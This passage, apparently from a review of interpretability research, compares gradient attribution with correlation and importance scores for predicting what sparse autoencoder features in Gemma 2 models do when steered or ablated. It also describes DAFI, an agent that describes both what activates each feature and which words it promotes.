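where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For small steering steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly. The slope was much too large. The median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the slope, depending on the model.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by a published importance score, which uses only activations and outputs, barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their overall results after seeing them.

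Ablating features one at a time showed that the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the fitted line. The line scored below 50% because many features are inactive at the last token, and for those it predicts no change, which counts as an error. Averaging each feature's score over the whole prompt nearly eliminated such predictions, but the sign of the averaged score was still opposite to the attribution's for 16% to 54% of features.

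The researchers also checked how often each method ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first. The table shows the number of successes across 28 combinations of model and task. Random choice would succeed in about 3.3 of them.

| Ranking | Step of one standard deviation | Step of one maximum activation | Step of five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
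| Slope of the fitted line | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |

Attribution clearly performs best for small and medium steps, but at five times the maximum activation it is hardly better than chance, because a gradient describes only small changes. All the candidates had already passed a statistical test on the importance score, which restricts the range of scores and makes it harder to identify the best feature from them.

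In a separate test without that restriction, the researchers used each method to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated them on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations, and than those chosen by the importance score in 23. However, the researchers chose the attribution sets to have the largest combined effect, so the features in a set tend to push the answer the same way. Correlation sets can mix features that raise the answer's probability with others that lower it, and these effects partly cancel.

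Correlation worked well for Huang and colleagues and badly for Guo and colleagues, but the results are compatible. Huang and colleagues chose large groups of neurons by their correlation with the concept's tokens and compared them with random groups. This mostly worked in the first layer. Guo and colleagues chose at most ten features by their correlation with the probability of the answer. Correlation may be good enough to find a large group that contains the important units but still be a poor guide to which of them matter most.

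A feature's effect can also vary from one prompt to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that few features have a consistent effect along a single direction. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts, had more regular effects than those involved in operations that depend on context. Results from a single task may therefore be an especially poor guide to what features of the second kind do.

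### Describing both what activates a feature and what it promotes

If a feature's activating inputs don't reveal its effect, a description needs to cover both. *From Input to Output* presents an agent, DAFI, that writes three descriptions of each SAE feature: what activates it, which words become more likely when the agent changes the feature's activation, and how the two are connected. DAFI tests and revises these descriptions for up to ten rounds, using a score for each:

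- The input score combines the share of matching texts that activate the feature with the share of near misses that leave it inactive.
- The output score rises when the description covers the promoted words and falls when it wrongly includes suppressed ones.
- The functional score is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the stated connection.

On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, an earlier method that describes the words a feature promotes. DAFI revises its descriptions in response to these scores, so some advantage is expected. It also uses about 150 times as much text as Token Change, though slightly less than SAGE.

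The researchers then compared the input and output descriptions of 215 features for which both had passed.

| Relation | Share | Example: activates on | Example: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

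The two descriptions therefore differed for 70.7% of the features, but this figure depends on how strictly one separates concepts. Someone who knew only that a feature responds to tourism could probably guess that it promotes holiday destinations. An input label is more misleading for the 7% of features whose two descriptions have no established connection, since nobody would guess that a feature that responds to "progress" promotes British spellings.

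Describing both the input and output sides of a feature also helped with choosing which features to steer. In a test on 500 concept–feature pairs, selecting features with DAFI gave a 23.2% better result than using all of them, and a 30.5% better result than selecting by output score alone. These figures imply that selecting by output score did about 6% worse than using all the features. This is surprising, because Arad and colleagues, who proposed that score, found that features with high output scores steer much better. How well the score works may depend more on the model, the layer or the steering procedure than their results suggested.

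DAFI's output descriptions still cover what a feature can promote when someone changes it, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. To test whether the model relies on the tourism feature to name destinations, a researcher could ablate the feature in ordinary travel writing and measure whether "Malibu" and "Kauai" become less likely. If they don't, other features may be promoting the same words, which the researcher could test by ablating those features along with the tourism feature.
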